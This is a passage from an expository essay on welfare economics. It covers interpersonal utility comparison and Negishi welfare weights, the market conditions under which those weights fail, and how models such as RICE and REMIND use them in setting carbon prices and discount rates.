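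Hammitt reviews several ways to make the comparison and finds that each rests on a strong assumption. One is to assume that a small rise in the chance of surviving the year adds the same wellbeing for everyone. If a rich woman would pay $5,000 for it and a poor man $500, her marginal utility of income would then be a tenth of his. Another is to study how people spread their spending over time, but the same saving behaviour fits many scales of wellbeing. A third is to assume that governments set income taxes to maximise social welfare, but tax rates may also reflect extra concern for people who are badly off, or worries about incentives.

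The answer can even reverse depending on the convention used to compare different people's utilities. Economists often set everyone's utility to 0 at one reference income and to 1 at a higher one. At incomes in between, a person who is more cautious about gambles then counts as better off than a bolder person with the same income. Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber instead match people's utility and marginal utility at a single income, such as the poverty line, which makes the cautious person count as worse off at every other income.

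### Counting noticeable differences

Argenziano and Gilboa try to base comparisons of people's utilities on the limits of human perception. Their example is Frank and Ted, economics professors in the same department, who both want the only reserved parking spot near the building. Frank uses a wheelchair and Ted can walk. Efficiency doesn't settle who should get the spot, since each is worse off if the other gets it. Ted agrees that Frank should have it, but points out that they are both about to teach students that comparing people's utilities has no scientific basis.

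Psychologists define a just-noticeable difference as the smallest change in something that a person can detect with a given reliability, typically 75 percent of the time. In 1956, Duncan Luce applied the idea to consumer choice. Nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, so a coffee drinker is indifferent between any number of grains and one more. If indifference carried over from each cup to the next, she would not care how much sugar was in her coffee, but most people do care. Luce therefore assumed that a person prefers x to y only when the utility of x exceeds the utility of y by more than a threshold, δ.

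This assumption removes most of the freedom to choose a utility scale. Any function that represents the person's choices must have the same number of δ-sized steps between two given outcomes, so we can compare the sizes of gaps. We can then observe whether marginal utility declines. A starving person notices what ten cents buys, while someone who spends $500 a day is unlikely to notice what another dollar buys.

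To compare different people, Argenziano and Gilboa adopt a proposal that Francis Edgeworth made in 1881: "Just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable." They derive it from an axiom they call Consistency, under which society prefers a change to one person's bundle of goods if and only if that person does. So society ignores a change that the person can't notice, and registers one as soon as the person does. One step therefore counts the same for society whether it is Frank's or Ted's. Adding the steps gives a sum of utilities in which each person's weight is one over their own δ. Between whole steps, the theorem guarantees only that social welfare rises when someone's utility does. They call this rule "one person, one vote". Frank notices every stair, while Ted climbs them without thinking, so Frank has more steps at stake and gets the spot.

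Perception experiments could tell us how many steps a change is worth to Frank and to Ted, but the moral claim that their steps are equally important comes from the Consistency axiom, which someone could reasonably reject. Argenziano and Gilboa give an awkward case in which a wine connoisseur and a novice have to share a fine bottle and an ordinary one. The connoisseur notices more differences between the wines, so the rule gives her the fine bottle, although she may have learned to notice them only because she could afford good wine. In *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (2018), they respond with a two-period model in which people's taste improves as they drink. The planner then gives the novice some of the good wine early, so that he can enjoy it more later. This helps, but it makes the answer depend on a forecast of how people's tastes will develop.

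Yew-Kwang Ng, who derived a similar result in 1975, replied that the two results are the same apart from units. He gives each person one unit of utility per noticeable step and so calls his result unweighted utilitarianism, whereas Argenziano and Gilboa let the units differ and correct for this with weights. Ng also argues that their claim that data on consumer choices are enough to compare people's utility holds only if people care about nothing but their own consumption and public goods don't change. He adds that even then market data are usually too coarse to reveal the steps, so someone would have to run experiments. Argenziano and Gilboa suggest that, instead of measuring everybody, policymakers could use health and age as a rough guide, which would be enough to justify parking spots for disabled people.

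### One dollar, one vote

If utility is measured in a common unit, we can ask how far the market's weights are from equal. Argenziano and Gilboa restate the welfare theorems as two "utilitarian welfare observations". The first is Negishi's result that every competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of utilities. The second is the converse, that any allocation a planner would choose with positive weights is a competitive equilibrium for some endowments. The converse can be proved by giving each person the planner's bundle as their endowment, so that nobody wants to trade.

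They then assume that a noticeable change in any good is a fixed percentage of the amount a person already has, a regularity that psychologists call Weber's law. With Consistency applied to goods as well as people, this makes each person's utility a sum of logarithms, each multiplied by the person's sensitivity to that good. At the market outcome, for any given good,

weight × sensitivity / quantity

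is the same for everyone. If everyone is equally sensitive to one of the goods, their weights must be proportional to the amounts of it they have. Argenziano and Gilboa suggest that this good could be the money that people save for their children. Each person's weight is then their wealth, and the market follows the rule "one dollar, one vote".

Whether the slogan holds depends on which good people are assumed to be equally sensitive to. Argenziano and Gilboa also mention calories and sleep. A person with ten times the wealth does not eat ten times the calories or sleep ten times as long, so the same formula applied to sleep would give nearly equal weights. People therefore can't be equally sensitive to both sleep and savings and also follow Weber's law for both. Even with fewer assumptions, other things being equal, the more of a good someone has, the lower their marginal utility and the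 higher their weight. Argenziano and Gilboa call this property "troubling". They left the argument about markets out of the main text of the 2018 version.

### Does the market have a social welfare function?

DeLong treats the weights as the market's social welfare function and works out the consequences in a comic conversation between professors, *A Non-Sokratic Dialogue on Social Welfare Functions* (Equitable Growth, 2003). With η = 2, Bill Gates gets about 400 million times the weight of one of the professors, who gets about 40,000 times the weight of an average Bengali peasant. DeLong's later comment in *Must-Read* (Equitable Growth, 2016) uses logarithmic utility (η = 1), which makes each person's weight equal to their lifetime wealth. Gates's weight would then be only about 20,000 times the professor's, so the size of the effect depends heavily on η.

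In the dialogue, one professor objects that economists are neutral about distribution and care only about efficiency. The other replies that ignoring distribution means assuming that shifts in it don't matter, which can be true only if each person's weight is inversely proportional to their marginal utility of wealth.

This answer is right about anyone who ranks policies by adding up dollars, because they treat a pure transfer as worth nothing. It is less convincing about someone who uses only the Pareto criterion, because that criterion does not rank two efficient outcomes, and an economist who declines to rank them is not saying that they are equally good.

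Ng offers a different defence of neutrality. He accepts that a dollar is worth much more to a poor person than to a rich one, but argues that individual projects should still count every dollar equally and that taxes and transfers should deal with inequality. Suppose a project costs the poor $5 million and brings the rich $8 million. If the government then takes $7 million from the rich and gives $6 million to the poor, both groups end up $1 million ahead, even though $1 million is lost in the transfer. The argument is strong if the government makes the transfer, but otherwise the project leaves the poor $5 million worse off.

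DeLong's phrase can also mislead, because weights of this kind exist for every efficient outcome, whatever its history. Suppose that in the smaller grain and cloth economy, Ben steals two of Ada's four sacks before the market opens. Each then owns two units of each good, so they have nothing to trade. The weights that match this outcome are equal, but the theft hasn't made the market any fairer. The weights reflect what people own and what it is worth, but not how they came to own it.

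Argenziano and Gilboa similarly defend the market by arguing that free trade only improves on what people start with, so the blame for unequal weights belongs to the endowments. They imagine an economy whose only good is money. Nobody can trade and every allocation is efficient, yet "one dollar, one vote" still describes the weights. They criticise competitive markets for leaving inequality in place, which is a milder charge than creating it.

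The original grain and cloth economy supports this. If we treat Ada's and Ben's logarithmic utilities as comparable, trade raised hers by 0.04 and his by 0.45. Ben, the poorer of the two, gained about eleven times as much, although his Negishi weight is a third of hers.

This defence is limited because the market determines what an endowment is worth. When Ada and Ben had different tastes, the price of grain alone raised Ada's share of the wealth from three quarters to five sixths. Endowments also include the proceeds of earlier trades, so over a lifetime it is hard to distinguish accepting inequality from creating it.

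### Weights as a measure of contribution

A more ambitious defence holds that the weights are what people have earned. Anagnostopoulos, Carceles-Poveda and Tauman (2018), in *Value Preserving Welfare Weights for Social Optimization Problems*, start by asking how much each unit of a good contributes to welfare. They impose three axioms on any answer:

- The units in which we measure goods and utility must not matter, so a kilogram of apples contributes a thousand times as much as a gram.
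- If welfare is a sum of separate parts that depend on separate goods, each good's contribution depends only on its own part.
- A small change in the welfare function or the quantities changes the contributions only a little.

Only a constant multiple of marginal welfare (the amount by which welfare rises with one more unit of the good) satisfies all three.

A person's social contribution is the value, at these marginal rates, of what they bring to the economy. Their private contribution is the value of the bundle they end up with, measured by what it adds to their own weighted utility. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues call weights "value preserving" if the ratio of the two is the same for everyone.

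We can check this in the smaller economy. With the market weights of 0.75 for Ada and 0.25 for Ben, an extra unit of either good adds 0.125 to the planner's sum. Ada brings and receives six units, worth 0.75, and Ben brings and receives two, worth 0.25, so the ratio of value brought to value received is one for both. With equal weights, Ada still brings 0.75 but receives only 0.5, while Ben brings 0.25 and receives 0.5, so her ratio is three times his.

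Anagnostopoulos and colleagues prove that in an economy where the welfare theorems hold, the value-preserving weights are exactly the Negishi weights. If firms make profits, a person's contribution has to include their share of what the firms produce. A government that uses these weights and can levy lump-sum taxes taxes each person in proportion to their wealth, leaving the distribution of wealth unchanged. With equal weights, the same government would equalise income and consumption completely. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues link their principle to Gregory Mankiw's 2010 "just deserts" theory, under which people should receive compensation in line with what they contribute. They also cite survey evidence that only a minority of people consider equal weights, and the taxes they imply, fair.

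Anagnostopoulos, Carceles-Poveda and Tauman (2016), in an earlier version of *Value Preserving Welfare Weights for Social Optimization Problems*, also object that the allocation under equal weights depends on the units of utility. If we multiply Ben's utility by ten, an equal-weight planner who had given him half of everything now gives him ten elevenths. They call this property undesirable, and value-preserving weights don't have it. That is an advantage if the scale of utility is arbitrary. But if the scale reflects a real difference, such as Frank losing more than Ted by parking far away, a rule that cancels every change of scale discards that information too. Under such a rule, Ted gets the parking spot if he is rich enough to outbid Frank.

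Measuring contribution this way is also somewhat circular. The marginal value of a good depends on the weights of the people who want it, so a person contributes more, by this measure, when their customers are rich. In the version of the economy where tastes differ, Ada's grain is worth twice as much as Ben's cloth partly because Ada, who likes grain, has most of the weight. An owner's contribution also includes everything they own, such as inherited land, which would be just as fertile if somebody else owned it.

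In the 2016 version of their paper, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues say that the result gives "some support" to Mankiw's view that market allocations are just, but only in an economy without frictions. In the 2018 version, they say that they offer no new arguments about fairness. They write that someone who believed that people deserve all the differences they start with could call the principle just, and that equal weights would be easier to justify if those differences were all luck.

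Value-preserving weights can also be calculated where the welfare theorems fail, such as when the government has to use taxes that distort people's choices. In those cases the weights can favour people other than the wealthy. In one example, people differ in both ability and inherited wealth, and neither can be traded. The value-preserving government tends to redistribute towards people with high ability and little wealth, and to reward effort, whereas a government with equal weights helps anyone with a low income, whatever the cause.

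## When does the method fail to reproduce what markets do?

A planner who gives everyone's utility a positive weight always chooses an efficient outcome, so no positive weights can reproduce an inefficient market outcome. Pollution, monopolies and taxes on trade usually make market outcomes inefficient.

### Pollution and monopoly

Suppose Ada has 12 sacks of grain, Ben has 4, and anyone can turn a sack of grain into a unit of fuel. Ada and Ben again stand for thousands of identical people. Each person's utility is the logarithm of their grain plus the logarithm of their fuel, minus a loss from smoke. Everyone loses one sixth of a unit of utility for each unit of fuel burned per pair of one Ada and one Ben. One person's fuel adds almost nothing to the smoke, so everyone ignores the smoke and turns half their grain into fuel. Ada ends up with 6 units of each good and Ben with 2, so each pair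 burns 8 units of fuel.

The planner takes the smoke into account and burns 4 units of fuel whatever the weights, compared with 8 in the market. With weights of 0.75 for Ada and 0.25 for Ben, Ada gets 9 sacks of grain and 3 units of fuel, Ben gets 3 sacks and 1 unit, and each gains 0.38 units of utility over the market outcome. Other weights only change how they share the grain and fuel.

The market outcome does solve a different maximisation problem. Suppose the planner uses the same weights but treats the smoke from 8 units of fuel as fixed. The planner then has no reason to burn less, and chooses the market allocation, which produces exactly that much smoke. In *On Characterizing Equilibria of Economies With Externalities and Taxes*, Kehoe, Levine and Romer (1990) describe equilibria in economies with externalities (effects on others that prices don't cover) and taxes as solutions to optimisation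 problems, much as Negishi did for economies without them. This often helps with computing the equilibria or deriving their properties. However, they warn that the problem a particular equilibrium solves is often difficult to find, especially when there are several equilibria. An economy that runs over time may have a continuous range of equilibria even with a single representative consumer. There is then only one weight, so the weights can't select among those equilibria.

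The modified problem also gives no basis for measuring welfare. In the example, its solution matches the market only because the planner ignores the harm from the fuel.

Another response is to add the missing markets. Hammond describes a scheme in which everyone who pollutes pays a price equal to the total damage from one more unit, and each person is paid an individual price for putting up with it. At the planner's allocation above, one more unit of fuel does 1.5 sacks' worth of damage to Ada and 0.5 to Ben, so the charge is 2 sacks per unit. The charge on the 4 units raises 8 sacks, of which Ada receives 6 and Ben 2 as compensation. At those prices Ada and Ben choose the planner's allocation, and Negishi's theorem holds again.

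Hammond credits David Starrett with finding a serious flaw in the scheme, which is that harmful externalities always create non-convexities. A laundry that has already closed loses nothing from more smoke, so at any positive price it would sell unlimited permission to pollute, and the market could not clear. Charging only the polluters achieves less. Hammond (1994) finds that when each person has a negligible effect on an externality, such charges lead to outcomes that are efficient only for a given level of that externality.

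The theorem fails in a similar way under monopoly. In the first grain and cloth economy, where Ada owned 90 sacks and 60 rolls, competition led to a price of one roll per sack. Suppose Ada is now a single person who can set the price. She does best by charging about 1.84 rolls per sack, and Ben then buys 6 sacks instead of 15. Ada ends up with 84 sacks and 71 rolls, and Ben with 16 and 29. Both would be better off if Ada had 78 of each good and Ben had 22 of each. Any planner who maximises a weighted sum in this economy gives each person as much grain as cloth, so no weights lead to the monopoly outcome.

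It does maximise Ada's utility alone if the planner must let Ben buy whatever he wants at some price. Kim (2019), in *Time-consistent decisions and rational expectation equilibrium existence in DSGE models*, a short note on macroeconomic models, suggests a general version of this. Negishi's proof, Kim argues, requires only that the feasible combinations of utilities form a convex set with the equilibria on its boundary, so one could redefine "feasible" to exclude allocations that price-setting firms would prevent. That may work in theory, but the modeller must already know how the firms behave, and the new set may not be convex.

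### Risks that people cannot insure against

Negishi's economy has a market for everything, including promises that depend on events, such as a promise to deliver a sack of grain if the harvest fails. Economists call markets incomplete when some of these are missing.

Suppose next year's output is equally likely to be 110 in a boom or 90 in a slump, and Ada and Ben both have logarithmic utility. With complete markets, Ada might get 60 percent and Ben 40 percent in either case, and a planner using a single pair of weights would choose the same split. Now suppose Ben can only lend at a fixed rate of interest, so that he gets 40 whatever happens and Ada gets 70 in the boom or 50 in the slump. A planner would choose this only if Ben's weight were 0.57 times Ada's in the boom and 0.8 times hers in the slump, so no single pair of weights reproduces the outcome. The outcome is also inefficient,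 because both would have higher expected utility if Ben got 45 in the boom and 36 in the slump, with Ada taking the rest.

Economists who study asset prices use such changing weights, which they call stochastic. Basak and Cuoco (1997), in *An Equilibrium Model with Restricted Stock Market Participation*, start from a survey in which 72.4 percent of American households held no stocks in 1984. Their model has two groups. Stockholders can trade shares and bonds, while everybody else can only hold bonds. The non-stockholders' weight relative to the stockholders', λ, is the ratio of the stockholders' marginal utility of consumption to the non-stockholders'. (This λ is a different quantity from the marginal utility of income in Negishi's proof.) If both groups have logarithmic utility, λ is simply the non-stockholders' consumption divided by the stockholders', and it follows the rule

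dλ = −(λ + λ²) σ dw,

where dw is a random shock to the economy and σ is the volatility of total consumption. So when a shock raises total consumption by one percent, λ falls by about 1 + λ percent. If non-stockholders consume two thirds as much as stockholders, their weight falls by about 1.67 percent. A planner with fixed weights would have given them a share of the gain, and the fall in their weight cancels that share exactly. Stockholders therefore bear all the risk.

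This helps to explain why stocks have paid so much more than bonds and why interest rates have been so low, two long-standing puzzles. With complete markets, matching the historical reward for holding risky stocks requires a coefficient of risk aversion of 10.5, and the model then predicts a real interest rate of 11.6 percent, against a historical average of 0.8 percent. Basak and Cuoco assume that non-stockholders account for 68 percent of consumption, and match the same reward with a coefficient of 3.3 for stockholders and 1.3 for the economy as a whole. The predicted interest rate is then 1.3 percent. This simple calibration to American data from 1889 to 1978 shows that the mechanism is large enough to matter, but doesn't establish that it is the right explanation.

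In the model with logarithmic utilities, opening the stock market to everyone would help non-stockholders but hurt stockholders, because stockholders benefit from borrowing at low interest rates from people who have nowhere else to put their savings.

Cuoco and He (2001) show in *Dynamic Aggregation and Computation of Equilibria in Finite-Dimensional Economies* that, when the number of possible events is finite and the equilibrium is efficient, the planner's objective is the usual weighted sum with fixed weights. If the equilibrium is not efficient, the planner's utility function depends on the event. Basak and Cuoco mention similar varying weights in models where people face borrowing limits or hold different beliefs. Climate models such as RICE also change their weights over time, but for a different reason.

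If a planner may use new weights for every event, any division of that event's output that gives everyone something maximizes the weighted sum for some choice of weights, however unfair or wasteful the arrangement that led to it. So maximizing the sum is no longer evidence that the market does anything well. The only informative part is the rule for how the weights change, which Basak and Cuoco derive from the restriction on who can buy stocks.

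### Several market outcomes

Even a perfectly competitive economy can have more than one equilibrium. In a standard textbook example, Ada owns 2 sacks of grain and about 0.7717 rolls of cloth, and Ben owns the reverse. Ada's utility is her number of sacks minus 1/(8y⁸), where y is her number of rolls, so she needs about one roll and spends any further income on grain. Ben's utility is the same with the goods swapped. Markets clear at three different prices:

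| Price of a sack, in rolls | Ada's weight divided by Ben's | Ada's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.46 | 1.78 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.78 | 1.46 |

When grain is expensive, Ada is richer and demands more grain, which keeps it expensive. When grain is cheap, Ben is richer and demands more cloth, which keeps grain relatively cheap. All three outcomes are efficient, so an instruction to reproduce "the market outcome" doesn't determine which weights the planner should use, and Ada and Ben would disagree about the choice.

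A search for the weights makes this choice implicitly, through its starting point. If Negishi's rule starts with slightly more weight on Ada than on Ben and takes small steps, it ends at two to one in her favour. If it starts with slightly more weight on Ben, it ends at two to one in his. It stays at equal weights only if it starts exactly there. The same happens in GAMS's computer model *Multiple Equilibria in a simple GE Model*, which is based on a 1985 example by Timothy Kehoe. The model has four consumers, four goods and three equilibria, and the solver may find any of them depending on where it starts. Kehoe's *Computation and Multiplicity of Equilibria* (1991) says that equilibria are difficult to compute, and that there can be several, because they are usually solutions to fixed-point problems instead of convex optimisation problems.

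### Utilities that are not concave

When utilities are not concave, maximizing the weighted sum can give an outcome far from the market's, as in Goeree's Cobb-Douglas example. One person's utility is x√y and the other's is √x·y, where x and y are the amounts each has of two goods, and there is one unit of each good. If the two have equal incomes, the first person buys two thirds of x and one third of y, and the second buys the rest. Each has a utility of 0.385, and by symmetry their Negishi weights are equal. The sum of their utilities is 0.77, but it would be 1 if either person had everything.

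The market outcome has the smallest sum of any efficient allocation, because moving goods towards either person raises it. Changing the weights doesn't help, since the planner always gives everything to the person with the larger weight. The method fails because doubling a person's bundle nearly triples their utility, so concentrating goods in one person's hands raises the sum.

Taking logarithms of the utility numbers makes Negishi's method work here, and it is harmless if those numbers only represent people's preferences. But if they measure how well off people are, the logarithm replaces that measure with a different one, so the planner no longer maximises a sum of wellbeing.

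In the example based on Fenchel's work, no change of utility scale makes the method work. Both people have the utility x + √(y + x²), and each owns half a unit of each good. They have no reason to trade, so the market leaves each with a utility of 1.37. If one person got all of x and the other all of y, their utilities would be 2 and 1. With equal weights, the total would be 3 instead of the market's 2.73. With unequal weights, the planner gains even more by giving the larger utility to the person with more weight. So no weights select the market outcome, even though it is efficient.

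### What one has to know to set the weights

Even when all the conditions hold, someone still has to find the weights. The weights depend on equilibrium prices, so calculating them requires knowing each person's utility function and possessions, and what firms can produce. Negishi's search for the weights requires the same information. Anyone who has it could compute the market outcome without the weights.

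Negishi weights describe one equilibrium, so weights estimated from today's economy may no longer reproduce market outcomes after a change in resources, tastes or technology. In the smaller grain and cloth economy, Ada's weight was three times Ben's. Suppose Ben's stock of cloth then doubles from 2 rolls to 4. Cloth becomes cheaper, and the market gives Ben 1.33 sacks of grain and 2 rolls of cloth, which corresponds to weights of two to one. A planner who keeps the old weights gives him only 1 sack and 1.5 rolls, so part of his gain goes to Ada.

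In a distorted market, even today's weights can depend on which good we use to measure marginal utility. At the monopoly outcome, Ada's weight is 2.4 times Ben's if we use cloth and 5.3 times his if we use grain. Under competition, her weight is three times his with either good.

In the economy with smoke, the actual market yields clear weights of three to one, but a planner who uses them and counts the smoke burns 4 units of fuel instead of the market's 8. A market would also burn 4 if polluters paid for all the damage they did. An objective built on Negishi weights copies an ideal competitive market like this, where everything that matters to people has a price and nobody can set prices. To copy an actual market, someone would have to write its missing prices, monopolies and uninsured risks into the planner's problem one by one.

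## How did Negishi weights enter climate models, and what do they do in RICE?

Climate economists often use integrated assessment models, which join a model of the economy to a model of the climate, to estimate how the world economy would respond to a price on carbon emissions. William Nordhaus's early model DICE treated the world as one economy, so it needed no welfare weights. Nordhaus and Yang (1996), in *A Regional Dynamic General-Equilibrium Model of Alternative Climate-Change Strategies*, divided the world into regions and called the result RICE, the Regional Integrated model of Climate and the Economy. With several regions, the modelers have to choose how much weight to give each region's welfare.

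### What RICE maximises

RICE has ten regions, which Nordhaus and Yang sometimes merge into six to save computing time. The United States, Japan, China, the European Union, the former Soviet Union and India are separate regions, and the other four are groups of countries of similar size. Each region has its own population, capital stock and level of technology. It can consume its output, invest it, or spend it on cutting emissions. Emissions from every region warm the whole planet, but the damage differs between regions. Warming of 2.5°C costs the United States 1.1 percent of its output and the group called "rest of the world" 2.1 percent.

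In RICE, a region's utility in any year is its population times the logarithm of consumption per head. The model adds up each region's utility over time, discounting later utility by 3 percent a year. Economists call this percentage the pure rate of time preference because it discounts utility only for coming later. The planner maximises a weighted sum of the regions' discounted totals, where aᵢ is region i's welfare weight.

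Nordhaus and Yang compare three cases. In the market case, nobody cuts emissions. In the cooperative case, a planner cuts them wherever that is cheapest, as long as the global damage avoided is worth the cost. In the noncooperative case, each region maximises its own utility and takes the others' emissions as given, and the computer cycles through the regions until none would change its policy. For a group of 38 similar countries, the model counts only one thirty-eighth of the group's benefit from cutting emissions, because each country ignores the benefit to the other 37.

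Global emissions in 2000 fall by 9.7 percent with cooperation and 2.3 percent without it. The average carbon price is about $6 per ton of carbon with cooperation and 24 cents without, in 1990 dollars. The total gains over the market case, discounted to 1990, are $344 billion with cooperation and $43 billion without.

### What equal weights would do

In Nordhaus and Yang's data, output per head in 1990 was about $21,800 in the United States and $330 in China, at market exchange rates. With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar therefore adds about 67 times as much utility in China as in the United States. A planner with equal weights who could move goods freely would move them from rich regions to poor ones until consumption per head was the same everywhere. An equal division of the world's 1990 output would have given each person about $4,000, less than a fifth of the American figure and twelve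 times the Chinese one. The model's advice about carbon would hardly matter beside a recommendation to redistribute that much.

*Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (Stanton 2010) collects modellers' explanations for using the weights. Yang and Nordhaus tried equal weights in a later version of RICE in which regions could help each other only by transferring technology. The planner used those transfers to move capital out of the richest region, which they described as redistribution under the pretext of technology transfer. Klaus Keller and colleagues granted in 2003 that such flows would greatly improve social welfare, but wrote that without Negishi weights climate change would be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment".

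Capital can move between regions as a loan or as a gift. Lenders send capital wherever it earns the highest return, and a planner with equal weights also sends gifts wherever people are poorest. Stanton treats equalising the return on capital and equalising the marginal utility of consumption as the same goal, which is right if every region is equally productive. In RICE, technology differs between regions, so a poor region may offer no better return on capital than a rich one. The equal-weight planner would still send that region gifts, but lenders would send it nothing. Negishi's original weights prevent the gifts but still allow the loans.

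### Why Nordhaus and Yang chose the weights

Nordhaus and Yang wanted a baseline that matched the world's existing differences in population, technology and income, to see what different climate policies would change. Negishi's theorem gave them a way to calculate one. They wrote that they adopted the weights "not as a brief for the existing international distribution of resources and income" but because that distribution was the starting point for any improvement.

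Nordhaus and Yang's first method follows Negishi closely and gives each region a single weight for the whole period. A region may borrow and lend, but by the last year it must owe nothing and be owed nothing. The computer searches for weights at which every region meets this condition. Nordhaus and Yang call the result the "pure Negishi solution". They say the difficulty of finding a satisfactory algorithm was a major reason the project took so long. The full model took about six hours to run on a personal computer of the time.

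The pure solution produced very large loans between regions. When all regions have the same preferences and can borrow at the same interest rate, their consumption per head grows at the same rate. A poor region that expects fast growth therefore borrows heavily at first to consume well above its income, and repays when it is richer. Nordhaus and Yang point out that the weights don't cause this, since any other method of finding the competitive equilibrium would give the same loans. They considered the loans unrealistic and added limits based on observed behaviour. A region's net foreign debt and its current account deficit (roughly, what it borrows from abroad in a year) could each be at most a tenth of its annual output, and its exports could not exceed its output.

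According to Nordhaus and Yang, these limits made almost no difference to their results. However, they broke the link between the competitive solution and a single world carbon price. A ton of carbon does the same harm wherever it comes from, so the planner cuts emissions in each region until

aᵢ × marginal utility of consumption in region i × carbon price in region i

is the same for every region. If regions can lend freely, the weight times the marginal utility is already equal across regions in every year, so the carbon prices must be equal too. If a limit on borrowing binds, marginal utility falls faster in regions that grow faster, and no single weight can offset that for the whole period.

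Suppose consumption per head grows by 5 percent a year in India and by 2 percent in the United States, and the two carbon prices start out equal. With fixed weights, India's price would then rise about 3 percent a year faster than the American one, and would be twice as high after 24 years. Nordhaus and Yang assumed that countries could trade emissions permits, which would equalize carbon prices, so they wanted a solution with one price everywhere.

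*Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* gives two motives for the weights besides finding the equilibrium: preventing transfers between regions and obtaining a uniform carbon price. Nordhaus and Yang give the second motive directly in their 1996 article. They restrained capital flows with explicit limits on debt and deficits, not with the weights, and changed the weights afterwards to correct the carbon price.

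### A new weight for every period

The repair was to give each region a new weight in each period, equal to one over its marginal utility of consumption in that period:

aᵢ(t) = 1 / marginal utility of consumption in region i in period t.

With logarithmic utility, the weight is consumption per head. As in Negishi's proof, the computer has to search for a fixed point. It starts with arbitrary weights, solves the model, resets the weights from the resulting marginal utilities, and repeats until the weights stop changing. Nordhaus and Yang report that this converged very quickly and that they found no sign of multiple equilibria in their experiments. In a shorter version described by Stanton, the modeller runs the model once with no trade or transfers between regions, calculates the weights from that run, and then runs it again with those weights fixed.

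These are the time-varying Negishi weights. In any given period, an extra dollar of consumption adds the same amount to the planner's sum in every region, so transferring money between regions doesn't increase the sum. In the planner's rule for cutting emissions, the product of the first two terms is therefore the same in every region, so the carbon price must also be the same everywhere. Nordhaus and Yang calculate the weights for the baseline and keep them fixed when they change the climate policy, so that they measure every policy on the same scale.

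Regional incomes converge in RICE because Nordhaus and Yang assume that technology improves faster in poorer regions. Stanton writes that the weights freeze the current distribution of income between regions, but this is true only in that they prevent redistribution through transfers. The weights converge as incomes do. If consumption is proportional to income, Nordhaus and Yang's projections give an American 67 times the weight of a Chinese person in 1990, 6.6 times in 2100 and 3 times in 2200.

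The weights also don't make the planner protect the interests of the richest country. In the cooperative case, the United States gains $0.8 billion over the market case, compared with $2.9 billion when every region acts for itself. The rest of the world gains $225 billion instead of $17 billion. The planner accepts the smaller American gain because it counts dollars equally and the increase elsewhere is much larger.

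### Which other models use the weights

*Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* lists MERGE, REMIND and WITCH as other well-known models that use Negishi weights, citing papers from 2005, 2010 and 2012. The models don't all use the same kind of weights.

MERGE used Negishi's original kind of weights. Alan Manne, one of its builders, wrote in 1999 that each region's weight must equal its share of the world's wealth, and that the weights could be seen as "dollar voting rights". Stanton also quotes a 2005 description by Socrates Kypreos, in which the model solves a series of problems, each with one fixed set of weights, until it reaches an equilibrium. WITCH followed RICE in using time-varying weights. *On Differentiated Carbon Prices and Discount Rates* (Anthoff, Dennig and Emmerling, 2021) lists the 2009 version of WITCH among the models that use them, along with some work using the model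 FUND and a 2015 variant of RICE. These descriptions of MERGE and WITCH are more than a decade old and may not fit later versions.

More recent evidence comes from REMIND, a model from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK). *REMIND 1.7* (2020), a reference card from the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC), lists the Negishi approach as the model's method for adding up regional welfare. PIK's *80 optimization*, which documents the model's optimisation module, still includes a Negishi mode with one weight per region. According to IAMC's *Macro-economy*, the model adjusts these weights until each region's payments to and from the others balance over the whole period, as in Nordhaus and Yang's pure solution.

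However, PIK warns that the Negishi mode takes a great deal of computation, and recommends the "Nash mode" for nearly all purposes. In Nash mode, each region solves its own problem at given world prices, and the computer adjusts the prices until global markets clear. *Solution algorithms for regional interactions in large-scale Integrated Assessment models*, by Leimbach, Schultes and colleagues, shows that the two methods give the same solution when there are no externalities. In REMIND's default setting they differ slightly in welfare, because new energy technologies get cheaper as any region builds more of them, and no region counts the benefit to the others. A subsidy for those technologies removes the difference. REMIND's users can therefore reach the Negishi outcome without writing down any welfare weights. Choosing the market outcome still implies the weights, but they are harder to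 notice.

### How changing weights alter the discount rate

Negishi's fixed weights affect only the division between regions. If Ada's weight is three times Ben's in every year, the planner trades off Ada's present against her future exactly as she would. A weight that changes over time also affects the trade-off between present and future, because it makes a region's utility count for more in some years than in others.

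Anthoff and colleagues work out by how much. Suppose every region has the same constant elasticity of marginal utility, η, so that a region's weight is proportional to its consumption per head raised to the power η. Scale the weights so that they add up to one in each period. If a region's consumption grows at the rate g, its weight then changes each year by the factor

((1 + g) / (1 + ḡ))^η,

where ḡ is the growth rate of a world average in which richer regions have more influence. Utility next year already counts for less by the factor 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the pure rate of time preference. Multiplying the two factors gives, approximately, a new rate of time preference for each region:

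ρ + η × (ḡ − g).

A region that grows faster than average gets a lower rate of time preference, as if its people had become more patient, and a region that grows more slowly gets a higher one.

We can apply this to India and the United States, using RICE's 3 percent time preference and logarithmic utility (η = 1) and assuming average growth of 3 percent. The discount rate on goods in the table is how much more a person must receive next year to give up something now. By a rule Frank Ramsey published in 1928, it equals the rate of time preference plus η times the growth rate, since people who expect to be richer next year need a larger reward for waiting.

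| Percent per year | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of consumption per head | 5 | 2 |
| Time preference, as the modeller set it | 3 | 3 |
| Time preference under changing weights | 1 | 4 |
| Discount rate on goods, original preferences | 8 | 5 |
| Discount rate on goods, changing weights | 6 | 6 |

Each region's own growth rate cancels out of the last row, so every region has the discount rate ρ + ηḡ, and carbon prices can rise at the same speed everywhere.

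The changes are large in RICE itself, where Nordhaus and Yang's income projections imply that the Chinese weight rises about 2.1 percent a year relative to the American one between 1990 and 2100. With logarithmic utility, this creates a gap of about 2.1 percentage points between the two countries' effective rates of time preference, although Nordhaus and Yang set the rate at 3 percent in both. In their own tests, cutting the rate from 3 to 1 percent everywhere raised the cooperative carbon price for 2000 about fourfold. Anthoff and colleagues note that the discount rates used by Nordhaus and Nicholas Stern, who disagreed over how urgent climate action was, differed by about 1.5 points. The changing weights raise the effective rate in some regions and lower it in others, so the size of the gap alone doesn't determine which way the carbon price moves.

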